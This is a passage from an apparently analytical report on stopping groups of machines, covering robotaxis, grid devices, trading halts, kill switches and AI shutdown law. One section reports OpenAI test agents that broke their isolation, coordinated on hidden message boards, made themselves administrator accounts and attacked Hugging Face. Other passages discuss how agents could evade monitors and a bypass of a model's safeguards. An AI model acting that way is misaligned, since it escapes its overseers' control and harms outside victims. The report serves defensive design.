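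Short pauses can add up to a traffic jam when many cars need checks at the same time. Suppose 800 cars are in the area, each needs a check after every five minutes of driving, and a check takes one minute. Seventy assistants can complete 70 checks a minute, so each car gets one about every 11.4 minutes (800/70). It drives for five of those minutes and stands still for the other 6.4. A car alone in the same blackout would stand still for only one minute at a time.

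According to SFCTA, the stopped cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. City staff called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Overload delayed responses to both the hotline calls and the cars.

Waymo eventually suspended the service and told its cars to pull over and park. A manager told the city's supervisors that it had not done so earlier because its protocol was to get passengers to their destinations. That protocol is reasonable for a single car, but it kept more cars on the road as the jam grew.

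In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam could mean moving particular cars first. He suggests that this may be difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. One can also fault the cars individually, since a car should not stand in a junction. Smith argues for a minimum standard for the "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for the state in which an automated car may come to rest. A pause in a moving traffic lane might not qualify under such a standard.

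A stricter standard also would not provide more assistants or a working phone network. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, wants regulators to require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could cut power, block roads and interrupt communications at the same time, when ambulances most need the streets.

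In another mass stop, more than 100 robotaxis run by the internet company Baidu halted in traffic in the Chinese city of Wuhan on the evening of March 31, 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, and passengers were afraid to get out with cars passing on both sides. The police reported no injuries and blamed a "system malfunction".

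One commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers, which triggered each car's minimal-risk stop, and that other vehicles rear-ended some of them. Baidu has not confirmed this. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that Baidu had still not published a cause when it resumed service in some outer districts in August.

If the commentary is right, a dead-man trigger caused the jam. Unnecessary stops caused by losing contact in tunnels are scattered across the city and the day, but a server failure makes every car in the fleet reach its time limit at about the same moment. The number of stops per car per year does not show this difference. A draft mandatory Chinese standard completed in June 2026 would require a car's own system to respond sensibly when it loses contact or remote help. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous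 driving permits after Baidu outage* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the authorities also stopped issuing new permits for autonomous vehicles.

*Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) describes a smaller case in San Francisco on July 4, 2026, when holiday gridlock trapped about a dozen Waymos, some of them until their batteries ran out. A car that is stopped for too long can run out of battery and then be unable to obey an order to pull over.

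### Tighter limits for each machine

Designers could try to prevent group harm by tightening the limits on individual machines. If the group must not exceed a total L, each of n machines gets a limit of L/n. The four heaters would get 2.5 kW each, and the cable could never overheat. This is logically sound because it shrinks the individual acceptable sets until every combination lies in G. It also suits the heaters, because their number is fixed and their owner gives up only half a kilowatt from each.

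Equal limits can waste much more capacity when machines run at different times. Suppose 50 car chargers share a 100 kW connection, and each can deliver 7 kW. An equal limit for each charger is 2 kW. If only ten cars are charging one night, they use 20 kW and leave 80 kW unused. A car that needs 40 kWh then takes 20 hours to charge instead of less than six, even though the connection could supply all ten at full speed.

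The loss grows quickly with the number of machines. If any machine could otherwise use the whole of L, the safe combinations fill a region of volume Lⁿ/n!, while equal limits allow only a box of volume (L/n)ⁿ. The box contains a fraction

n!/nⁿ

of the safe combinations. This is half for two machines, but only about 0.04% for ten. Unequal limits would do no better, because equal ones give the largest possible box. Many of the excluded combinations may be ones that nobody needs, so the practical loss is usually smaller than the fraction suggests.

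Setting the limit also requires knowing n, the number of members in the group. If ten more chargers join and all 60 keep the old limit of 2 kW, they can draw 120 kW. Each new charger therefore requires a lower limit for all the others, including any that are out of contact. It is especially hard to know n for malware or for AI agents that start other agents.

When a group's power limit is divided equally among its machines, one machine that ignores its share can push the group over the limit. If one of the 50 chargers draws 7 kW while the rest draw 2 kW, the total is 105 kW instead of 100 kW. To stay within 100 kW with five such chargers, the designer has to cut the limit for the other 45 to about 1.4 kW.

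For the Polish grid, the limit would be impractically low. In the simulation for 2008, a sudden increase of 210 MW was enough to start the cascade. Soltan and colleagues' figures imply about 14 million households, so each could add less than 15 W at a time, enough for an LED bulb but not for a kettle. The grid normally works without such limits because people don't all switch on their kettles in the same second. A limit on total demand also would not have prevented the attack that raised demand in some places and lowered it in others. Preventing that would take a separate limit for every vulnerable line.

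The grid operator could instead leave the appliances alone and keep more capacity in reserve. Route Fifty reports that in a test on a standard model of the New England grid, protecting against a 9% jump in demand raised operating costs by about 6%. The extra cost may be worth paying, but the reserve protects only against attacks up to the planned size.

Some group harms cannot be divided into a share for each machine. With a separate rule for each device, a household could prevent the door from being unlocked while the camera is off only by always keeping the door locked or always keeping the camera on. Robotaxis cannot have a rule against stopping in a traffic lane, because they have to stop for pedestrians.

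With the car chargers, the waste comes from fixing the limits in advance. The connection can supply 14 chargers at 7 kW each, so only the fifteenth has to wait. But a charger that measures only its own current cannot detect whether 14 others are already running.

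## Ways to stop a group

The 50 car chargers on a 100 kW connection can each run at full speed if a controller limits how many run at once. The controller could hold 14 permits, each for 7 kW, and let a charger start only when a permit is free. This works for any group that becomes dangerous above a certain size, because the operator controls which machines join and does not have to judge how each one behaves.

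### Limiting who can join

Permits have to expire, because a charger that broke down while holding one would otherwise keep 7 kW out of use permanently. If permits last ten minutes, a controller that loses contact with a charger waits ten minutes, plus a margin for differences between their clocks, before it gives the permit to another charger.

The controller can fail too. The chargers could then fall back to an equal limit of 2 kW each, but only after every permit has expired. If the 36 waiting chargers started at 2 kW while the other 14 were still drawing 7 kW each, the total would be 170 kW. A charger also cannot distinguish a failed controller from a failed link to it, so the controller has to reserve 2 kW for each charger it cannot reach.

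Other groups are dangerous because of which machines they contain. In the house where a burglar could unlock the door and then switch off the camera, the owner could fit an interlock so that the door unlocks only while the camera is recording, and the camera switches off only while the door is locked.

AI agents can form a group just by exchanging messages. Among 1,200 agents, 719,400 pairs could communicate. Dividing the agents into 60 cells of 20, with no links between cells, leaves 11,400 pairs, and no agent can recruit more than 19 others. But agents in different cells can still communicate if they can read from and write to the same service, even one meant only for storing files.

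A permit system restricts only machines that cannot operate without a permit. An intruder who controls a charger's software can draw current without one unless the controller also operates a separate switch on that charger's supply. Counting members also fails if one person can register 20 devices under 20 names.

### Cutting off something every member needs

Copies of malware may share a feature that can be used to stop them, even though no one admits them to a group. In May 2017, the WannaCry malware was encrypting files on computers around the world, but each copy first checked whether a certain web address existed and stopped if it did. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the address, which halted most new infections within hours without anyone having to find the infected computers. This did not restore the files that WannaCry had already encrypted, and versions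 without the check soon appeared.

An operator who runs the machines has more to choose from:

| What the operator cuts | What stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Messages between members and attacks on distant systems | Anything a machine can do locally |
| Credentials | New access to the systems that accept them | Sessions already open, and access through stolen credentials |
| Computing | Programs on those processors | Copies on other processors, and machines that already have their orders |
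| Power | Everything without its own supply | Machines with batteries, and harm from machines that need power to stop safely |

A shared cut-off works only if every machine in the group depends on what the operator cuts off and cannot quickly find a substitute. It avoids the risk that a few machines keep running, as can happen when each has a separate stop, but if the shared switch fails, the whole group keeps running.

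A withdrawn credential may keep working until it expires, much as a machine keeps running on its last CIDER ticket. The systems that accept the credential could instead check it with the issuer at every use. This cuts the delay to seconds, but a fault at the issuer then locks everyone out.

Harmless members of a group usually need the same resources as harmful ones. For example, cutting the power to a street stops the compromised water heaters and a ventilator in a nearby home. Designers can limit this damage by giving each group its own credentials or network connection in advance.

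### The flash crash

A fast group of machines may do damage before an operator sees a reason to use a shared cut-off. Financial exchanges, where programs place a large share of the orders, therefore halt trading automatically. An exchange can stop all trading in its own market at once.

On May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructs this *flash crash*. At 2:32 p.m., an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value followed the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.

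High-speed trading firms bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. The reselling raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster. Every program was following its own rule, but the price still fell by more than 5% in under five minutes.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds to prevent a cascade of further falls. Selling pressure eased somewhat and buyers came back. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

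On the stock exchanges, however, each firm was stopping its machines independently. Many trading programs paused when prices moved sharply, so that staff could check whether the data was right. This was prudent for each firm, but with so many programs paused, some shares had almost no buyers left. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a cent or less and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

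The five-second halt is encouraging evidence that stopping everybody together can work, although nobody can know how the price would have moved without it. Economists still disagree about how much the large sale contributed to the crash.

### Halts for the whole market

US exchanges already had market-wide halts in 2010, but the lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and the Dow fell by only about 9% at its worst. The rules in force since 2013 use the S&P 500 and start lower:

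| Fall from the previous day's close | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Trading halts for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 13% | Trading halts for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

Each of the two shorter halts can happen only once a day. The halts apply on every US stock exchange, so traders cannot move their orders to one that is still open. The S&P 500 fell by more than 8% at its lowest point in the flash crash, so today's rules would have stopped trading that afternoon.

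The 7% halt stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. The index did not reach 13% on any of those days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms reviewed the four halts in 2021. It concluded that they had calmed the market without causing harm, and found no significant sign that traders had rushed to sell as the index neared the threshold. Some of the group's members had written the rules it was assessing, and it had no comparable market without halts to compare against. Even so, trading restarted in an orderly way each time.

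China's experience was much worse. In January 2016, its exchanges introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes when an index of 300 large companies fell by 5%, and for the rest of the day when it fell by 7%. The index reached both thresholds on the first day. On January 7, it fell by 5% within 15 minutes of opening. After the halt, it took only a minute or two to reach 7%, and the exchanges closed before 10 a.m. The authorities suspended the rule that evening.

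Traders may rush like this because anyone who wants to sell and expects a halt has a reason to sell first. Those sales lower the price and bring the halt nearer, a pattern economists call the *magnet effect*. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which the prospect of a halt lowers prices, makes them swing more as they near the threshold, and makes the halt more likely.

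The gap between thresholds probably matters. Once trading resumed in China, a further fall of two percentage points would stop people from selling for the rest of the day. In the US, the next halt required a further fall of six points and would last only 15 minutes. But the Chinese market was already falling for other reasons, so two bad days are too little evidence to show how much the rule added to the fall.

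Unlike a temperature sensor or a car charger, a program that plans ahead might act early in anticipation of a halt, if it can find out the threshold and would lose something when the halt comes. The operator could keep the threshold out of the program's reach, or choose a measure that the program has little power to change.

### Knight Capital's missing stop

A market-wide trading halt triggered by a fall in the main index does not stop harm that has little effect on that index. On August 1, 2012, the S&P 500 barely moved, but Knight Capital, one of the largest US share-trading firms, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

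According to the SEC's order against the firm (2013), Knight had installed new software on its order-routing servers, but a technician had missed one of the eight. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using years before, and the new software reused the setting that switched that function on. The function was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but engineers had moved the code that kept count, so it kept sending them. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

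No single order looked wrong, so a monitor could notice the problem only by adding up the orders and comparing the total with what the firm could afford. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected these trades, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, counting both shares bought and shares sold. If they grew at a steady pace, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have stopped the orders within the first second.

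Before trading opened that morning, Knight's system sent a group of employees 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. During the incident, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that had it. This made the problem worse, because those servers still held the old function and now ran it too.

An exchange could have refused Knight's orders, but it was less likely than Knight to know they were unintended. A stop therefore has to be at the level where somebody can recognise the harm. For a fleet of drones, this may mean separate limits for each drone, for all of one operator's drones, and for everything flying over a city.

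### Stopping in stages

Stopping a large group all at once can itself be a shock, as with the German solar panels that would all have disconnected at 50.2 Hz. Designers can reduce the shock by spreading the stops out. Suppose an operator has to stop 100,000 car chargers that are drawing 7 kW each, or 700 MW in total. If they all stop in the same second, the grid has 700 MW too much power. If each charger instead waits a random time of up to ten minutes, about 167 stop each second, and the load falls by only about 1.2 MW a second.

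The delay keeps the average charger running for another five minutes, which is acceptable if the fault is in the billing software but not if the chargers are catching fire. Knight Capital was losing about $10 million a minute, so it needed all its servers to stop at once. The operator can set the time limit in each stop command and stop the most dangerous machines first.

Robotaxis need to stop in a more deliberate order than random delays provide. In a blackout like San Francisco's, an operator could first clear the cars near fire stations and hospitals, then have the others pull over in batches that fit the free kerb space. The cars must still be able to drive and receive commands, so this has to start before the phone network is overloaded.

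Restarting needs the same care. If all 100,000 chargers resumed charging as soon as the operator lifted the stop, the grid would have to supply another 700 MW at once. Stock exchanges have a similar problem after a trading halt, so they reopen each stock with an auction that collects the waiting orders and sets a single price at which the most shares can trade.

Like a kill mechanism's other settings, the random delay has to be out of the software's reach.

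### The OpenAI agents of July 2026

In July 2026, a group of AI agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was still unaware that the group existed. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the tests launched tens of thousands of agents, which OpenAI meant to keep fully isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared service, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack.

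The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives these dates:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to agents in a test that are using the shared service as a message board, and advise that the test need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Heavy traffic from agents makes the service unavailable. OpenAI takes it offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
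| July 7 | Testing resumes after OpenAI has tightened the restrictions |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual account activity |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and shuts down the tests |

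OpenAI says it had also seen signs in May, when an internal team observed an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the signals could have prompted an earlier response. It adds that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents either did not know about the message board or did not understand what it meant.

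OpenAI shut the group down 23 days after the June alert, but only about a day after the July 19 alert. Most of the delay therefore came from recognising the group as a group. The same delay can make even a perfectly protected power cutoff act too late.

To shut the agents down, responders ended six sets of programs the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had made for themselves, and disabled 311 storage areas that had carried their messages, all in the first hours of July 20. The same day, OpenAI blocked the test from running anywhere, initially denied all outgoing network access for work in that research environment, and cut off the shared service, which it later removed.

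By July 23, OpenAI staff reported that they had shut down all work using the family of research models mainly responsible and had locked away the files containing them. On July 25, the company stopped all training and use of the model at issue and of models derived from it. On July 29, it found and shut down one more version from the same family. The company took ten days from the alert to reach the last copy it knew of, even though it was stopping its own models on its own computers.

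Stopping the agents one at a time would have been too slow. If a person had taken two minutes to examine and stop each of the 700 attackers, this would have taken about 23 hours. OpenAI was also starting new batches of agents on July 10 and 11, and many of those agents found the board and joined. Removing a leader might not have helped much either. METR estimates that the busiest coordinating agent gave out only about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active.

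The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were involved, so this was not a deliberate response to the attack. METR does not know why so many runs ended then. OpenAI is the only source for the dates of the shutdown, because METR did not examine the company's response and did not see its report before publishing its own.

Taking the shared service offline on July 5 stopped the agents from using it, but it stayed offline for only two days. OpenAI had treated the problem as a compromised service and restarted the tests once it had repaired the faults it knew about. A new message board appeared within about a day. A group that loses its means of communication can form again if its members, or others like them, return with the same task and another shared resource.

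Monitoring the whole group could have revealed the agents' communication much sooner. Within a few hours of the first message on the July board, over 50 agents had sent more than a thousand messages. OpenAI meant the agents to be isolated, so the expected number was zero, and an automatic halt could have had a very low threshold, perhaps ten agents, with little risk of stopping legitimate work. But a monitor can count messages only where its designers think to look, and nobody had intended the service to carry messages.

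### Cutting agents off from their models

An AI agent usually has two parts that can run in different places. One is a program that keeps track of the task and operates tools, such as a web browser. The other is the language model, which runs on specialised processors and may serve thousands of agents at once. At each step, the program sends the model a record of what has happened so far, and the model returns the next action. If the link between them breaks, the program receives no more actions to carry out.

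In August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on agents immediately, according to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. Stopping an agent's own process may not be enough, so the NCSC wants controls that can quickly restrict network access and break the connection between agents and the systems running their models. It also recommends keeping those systems separate from the ones where the agents act. The advice is interim, and formal guidance will replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

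Suppose 700 agents are running on 300 computers, and each needs a reply from the model every ten seconds. If all their requests pass through one gateway, closing it leaves every agent without instructions within about ten seconds, plus the time its last action takes. The operator does not need to know which computers the agents are on. Giving each agent its own identity, as the NCSC also advises, lets the gateway block one group while other customers keep using the same model.

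Cutting off the agents' access to their model does not stop programs they have already started. An ordinary program could keep copying files all night because it does not need the model. The operator therefore has to cut the network as well, and then look for what the agents left behind. The method also fails if the agents can reach a different model, for example with a stolen password for another company's service.

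The NCSC's advice includes measures that make a timely stop more likely. Turner lists real-time monitoring, named people responsible for each agent, and running early experiments in office hours, when staff can step in. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned after the summer's incidents that detection after the fact will not be enough.

### When there is no single plug

Even the company that runs a model may have no single switch to turn it off. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres, so cutting the power to one building leaves the others working. The company can still withdraw the model everywhere by software if it has a complete list of the copies and its control systems are sound. The version that OpenAI found on July 29 suggests that such a list can easily miss a copy.

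Copying a model is also quick. What a model has learned is stored in its *weights*, a long list of numbers. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each makes a one-terabyte file, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer in about 13 minutes. A copy does nothing until somebody runs it on suitable processors. The companies that rent out such processors could therefore still cut it off, but each would first have to recognise it among its customers' programs.

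Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The developer cannot then recall the model, because people can run their copies without the developer's help. A flaw that makes agents based on the model dangerous stays in each copy until the holder replaces that copy. A government could order the developer to shut down its own service, but this would not affect copies on other people's machines.

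In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a preliminary study for the US research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considered what governments could do about an AI that had spread around the world and posed an imminent catastrophic threat. He covered three options that a government might in principle carry out alone and at short notice. Vox orders them by how much damage they would do to everyone else.

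The mildest option is a specialised "tool AI", built to hunt down the rogue AI or take computing power away from it. It would have to spread through other people's computers without their consent to reach the rogue AI, and could damage those computers. If the tool AI went wrong, it would have to be stopped too.

The next option is to shut down the global internet. This is very difficult because the internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks with many alternative routes between them, and no authority controls them all. 112.ua's *How to Stop a Rampant AI*, a summary of Vox's article, gives this redundancy as the main obstacle. A shutdown would separate the copies of the AI but leave each one running in its own data centre. It would also disconnect hospitals, banks and the people trying to coordinate a response.

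The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that can drive damaging currents through power lines and electronics over a wide area. In 1962, a US test 400 km above the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 km away. A pulse strong enough to disable data centres could also disable the power grid, water pumps and hospitals. Well-shielded equipment might survive. Another nuclear power might mistake the launch for an attack and retaliate.

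Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025) reports RAND's conclusion that none of the three is reliable and that all would cause severe collateral damage. This is a strong argument for keeping the ability to stop a model while its copies are still few and their operators known. It is less relevant to cases like the July incident, where the agents depended on a model that OpenAI controlled throughout.

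A victim who wants to stop a group of agents also has to find out whose they are. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and attribution emerged as a key need. In July, Hugging Face could defend its own systems, but only OpenAI could turn off the attacking agents. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, it did so as a worried customer. The two companies connected the attack to OpenAI's agents three days later, when credentials that OpenAI had found among its agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced. The NCSC now encourages operators to label their agents' traffic so that outsiders can trace it.

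### Machines that oversee other machines

People cannot read everything a large group of agents produces. The agents on the July message board sent over 70,000 messages and files. At ten seconds each, one person would need 194 hours to read them, or nearly five working weeks, but the attack lasted only about three days. METR's investigators also had about 1,300 long records of individual agents, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

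To recognise a harmful group while it is still active, operators will need programs that monitor the agents. An overseer program can compare many agents at once and detect, for instance, that 50 with unrelated tasks are contacting the same outside company. It can then raise an alarm or close the gateway to the model. But an overseer is also a machine and may itself enter a bad state.

The harm a compromised overseer can do depends on its powers. If it can only stop other machines, the worst it can do is stop them needlessly, though this is still dangerous for robotaxis in traffic. If it can also start machines, change their tasks or issue credentials, it could direct the whole group, so an intruder would gain more by taking over the overseer than any number of ordinary members.

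If the overseer crashes, a dead-man trigger that only the overseer can renew would stop the group. But a corrupted overseer can keep renewing it, so people also need a way to withhold permission without going through the overseer.

A second overseer that watches the first would itself need watching, and if both use the same model, they may share blind spots. The chain has to end in something that engineers can check completely, as with Anderson's reference monitor. A small circuit could close the gateway whenever more than 50 agents contact one outside address within an hour, whatever the overseers report. Agents that spread their traffic over many addresses would get past this crude rule, but no message could stop the circuit from applying it.

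Agents can influence an overseer that reads their messages, which is a good reason not to let members of a group police one another. By the afternoon of July 11, most of the agents then active on the message board had joined the attack. Nobody had assigned them to keep watch, so their conduct is not a fair test of a purpose-built overseer, but it shows how quickly a group can draw in its members. An overseer should have its own credentials, and the agents should be able to send it only the record of what they do.

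Staff will sometimes have to switch off an overseer that they no longer trust. If the agents can keep working without it, they are unsupervised while it is off. If they have to stop, as they should when they could do serious harm, the operator loses the work they would have done, and a manager may be tempted to leave a suspect overseer running until the end of the week.

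## Who may use the switch

A thief who steals the operator's key can stop a drone that has a tamper-proof shutdown, because the mechanism checks the command's signature and the stolen key produces a genuine one. The drone's user cannot block the command, because hostile software or an intruder could use the same override to keep the drone flying. Better protection against tampering therefore gives more power to whoever holds the key. If one key covers a fleet, its holder can stop every machine at once.

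### Remote stops by makers and intruders

In 2022, Russian soldiers took farm machinery worth about $5 million from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine, and moved some of it to Chechnya. CNN reported that a remote lock then kept the combine harvesters from working. Few people would object to that use of the lock, but the manufacturer could also use it against a farmer in a dispute with the company.

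A Polish case shows how a maker might misuse such a lock. In December 2023, security researchers reported that software in trains built by Newag had immobilised them after they stood in competitors' workshops for maintenance. Newag denied installing such a lock and took the researchers to court.

Unauthorized people have also stopped machines. A car dealer in Austin, Texas, had fitted its cars with devices that let staff disable the ignition when a buyer fell behind on payments. In 2010, according to the police, a former employee used a colleague's login to disable more than 100 cars.

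The emergency stop on Poland's railways required no authentication. Any train that received a sequence of three tones on an open radio channel would brake, so anyone with a suitable radio could prevent a collision. In August 2023, someone transmitted the tones near Szczecin and stopped about 20 trains. Nobody was hurt, and the trains were running again within hours.

In February 2022, on the day Russia invaded Ukraine, intruders entered the management network of Viasat's KA-SAT satellite internet service and used ordinary management commands to overwrite the memory of tens of thousands of modems. The German manufacturer Enercon lost its remote connection to 5,800 wind turbines, which kept running on their own controls. If a dead-man trigger had been set to stop the turbines when they lost that connection, the intruders could have shut them down too.

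### The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026

A government can stop a machine without holding a key, through an order to the company that runs it. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the AI developer Anthropic. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards so that the model would identify security flaws and show how to exploit them.

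The controls restricted access only for foreign nationals. Anthropic said it could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all users. The department lifted the controls later in June, and Anthropic put the models back into service.

The Commerce Department was responding to what people might do with the models, and nothing in this account suggests that either model resisted being stopped. The episode shows that a stop can be only as selective as the mechanism that carries it out. To avoid cutting off everyone, a company has to be able to tell its customers apart before an order arrives.

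### One key holder or several

An operator can reduce the risk of misuse by requiring several people to agree to a shutdown. The kill mechanism stores each person's public key and acts only when it has enough valid signatures on the same command.

Suppose each key holder has a 5% chance of being unreachable or unwilling to act in an emergency. Each also has a 1% chance per year of misusing the key or losing it to an intruder. If these events are independent, the rules compare as follows:

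| Who can stop the machine | Chance that a necessary stop fails | Chance per year that someone can stop it wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| A single holder | 5% | 1% |
| Any one of three holders | 0.01% | 3% |
| Any two of three holders | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| All three holders together | 14% | 0.0001% |

Requiring two of three people to agree to a shutdown makes both wrongful stops and failures to stop less likely than giving the switch to one person. Letting any one of the three use it alone makes wrongful stops more likely, while requiring all three to agree makes failures to stop more likely.

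That advantage depends on the holders being independent. Three managers at one company may use the same login system, and all three may hesitate to switch off a profitable product. If a phone outage cuts off all the holders in 2% of emergencies, the two-of-three rule fails at least 2% of the time, nearly three times the rate in the table.

Agreement also takes time, so a sensor that triggers an emergency stop has to work without it.

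The operator can also limit how many machines one key controls. If a fleet of 10,000 drones has 100 keys that each control 100 drones, a thief with one key can stop only 1% of the fleet. But this helps little if the operator stores all 100 keys on the same server.

### Separate powers to stop and restart

A person who can stop a machine need not be able to restart it. If the machine is safe when off, stopping it wrongly usually means some lost work, while restarting it wrongly can bring back the original danger. The operator can therefore let any one of the three holders stop it but require two to restart it. With the figures above, a necessary stop would fail only 0.01% of the time, and the chance that someone could wrongly restart the machine would be 0.03% per year.

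Letting any one of the three keyholders stop the machine carries a 3% chance of a wrongful stop, and an intruder with one key could stop the machine again after every restart. The other two holders therefore need a way to cancel a stolen key. They should issue a replacement at the same time, because repeated cancellations could otherwise leave nobody able to stop the machine.

A ventilator needs the opposite arrangement, because a wrongful stop can kill the patient. Two people might have to agree to stop it remotely, but one could restart it alone. One person could order the patrol drone to land, but two would have to agree to cut its motors in flight.

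With a dead-man trigger, people stop the machine by withholding their signatures. If renewing permission takes signatures from k of n holders, any n − k + 1 of them can stop the machine by refusing. With three holders, a rule that all must sign lets any one of them stop the machine, even though it may look like a safeguard against misuse. If one signature is enough, the machine stops only if all three refuse.

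A thief who steals enough renewal keys can keep a dangerous machine running after its operator has withdrawn permission, but cannot use the keys to stop a machine.

### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, to design it so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. High-risk systems include AI that screens job applicants or helps to control critical infrastructure. The organisation using the system chooses the overseers and must give them the necessary training and authority.

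Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale, including for compliance with the human oversight requirements. However, Article 14 does not explicitly require the stop to work independently of the system's own software. A provider could argue that a button that only sends the software a request to stop is enough, although a separate article requires robustness and cybersecurity.

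Article 14 also requires two people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, before an organisation acts on it, with some exceptions. The act does not require a second person's consent to stop the system.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

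### Deactivating autonomous weapons

The EU act excludes military systems. In the United States, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, rewritten in January 2023, sets the rules for autonomous weapons. Military organisations that develop or buy these weapons must ensure that trained operators have clear procedures for activating and deactivating the weapons' functions. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must end the engagement or request further instructions from its operator.

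The directive also requires realistic testing of the whole weapon, and more testing after significant changes. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive applies to these weapons, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways.

An enemy who obtained the means to deactivate a weapon could disarm the force using it. The directive therefore calls for anti-tamper mechanisms and for measures to prevent unauthorised parties from taking control. But it is departmental policy, so the department's leaders can change it without a vote in Congress.

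### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed US proposal for civilian AI is a bill before Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23. It covers an AI system if its development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

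Covered companies would have to be able to stop a system from answering requests, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The department could order any of these steps after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind of incident is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Other kinds, such as a system interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction or hiding its actions from a monitor, require no minimum harm.

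Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out that the government would have no direct access to the companies' servers. There would therefore be no government key that an intruder could steal to stop every model. But a shutdown order would work only if the company were willing and able to carry it out.

The bill provides for fines of up to $20 million a day for violating an emergency order. The maximum fine for one day would equal about two weeks' revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year from its system, but only about three and a half hours' revenue for one that earns $50 billion. The government could also go to court, which may matter more to a large company.

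The bill does not explicitly require companies to test the switch, although the department would have to check compliance after an order. A technical defect would not count as a violation if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it. The bill also has no rule on who may approve a restart or what evidence they need.

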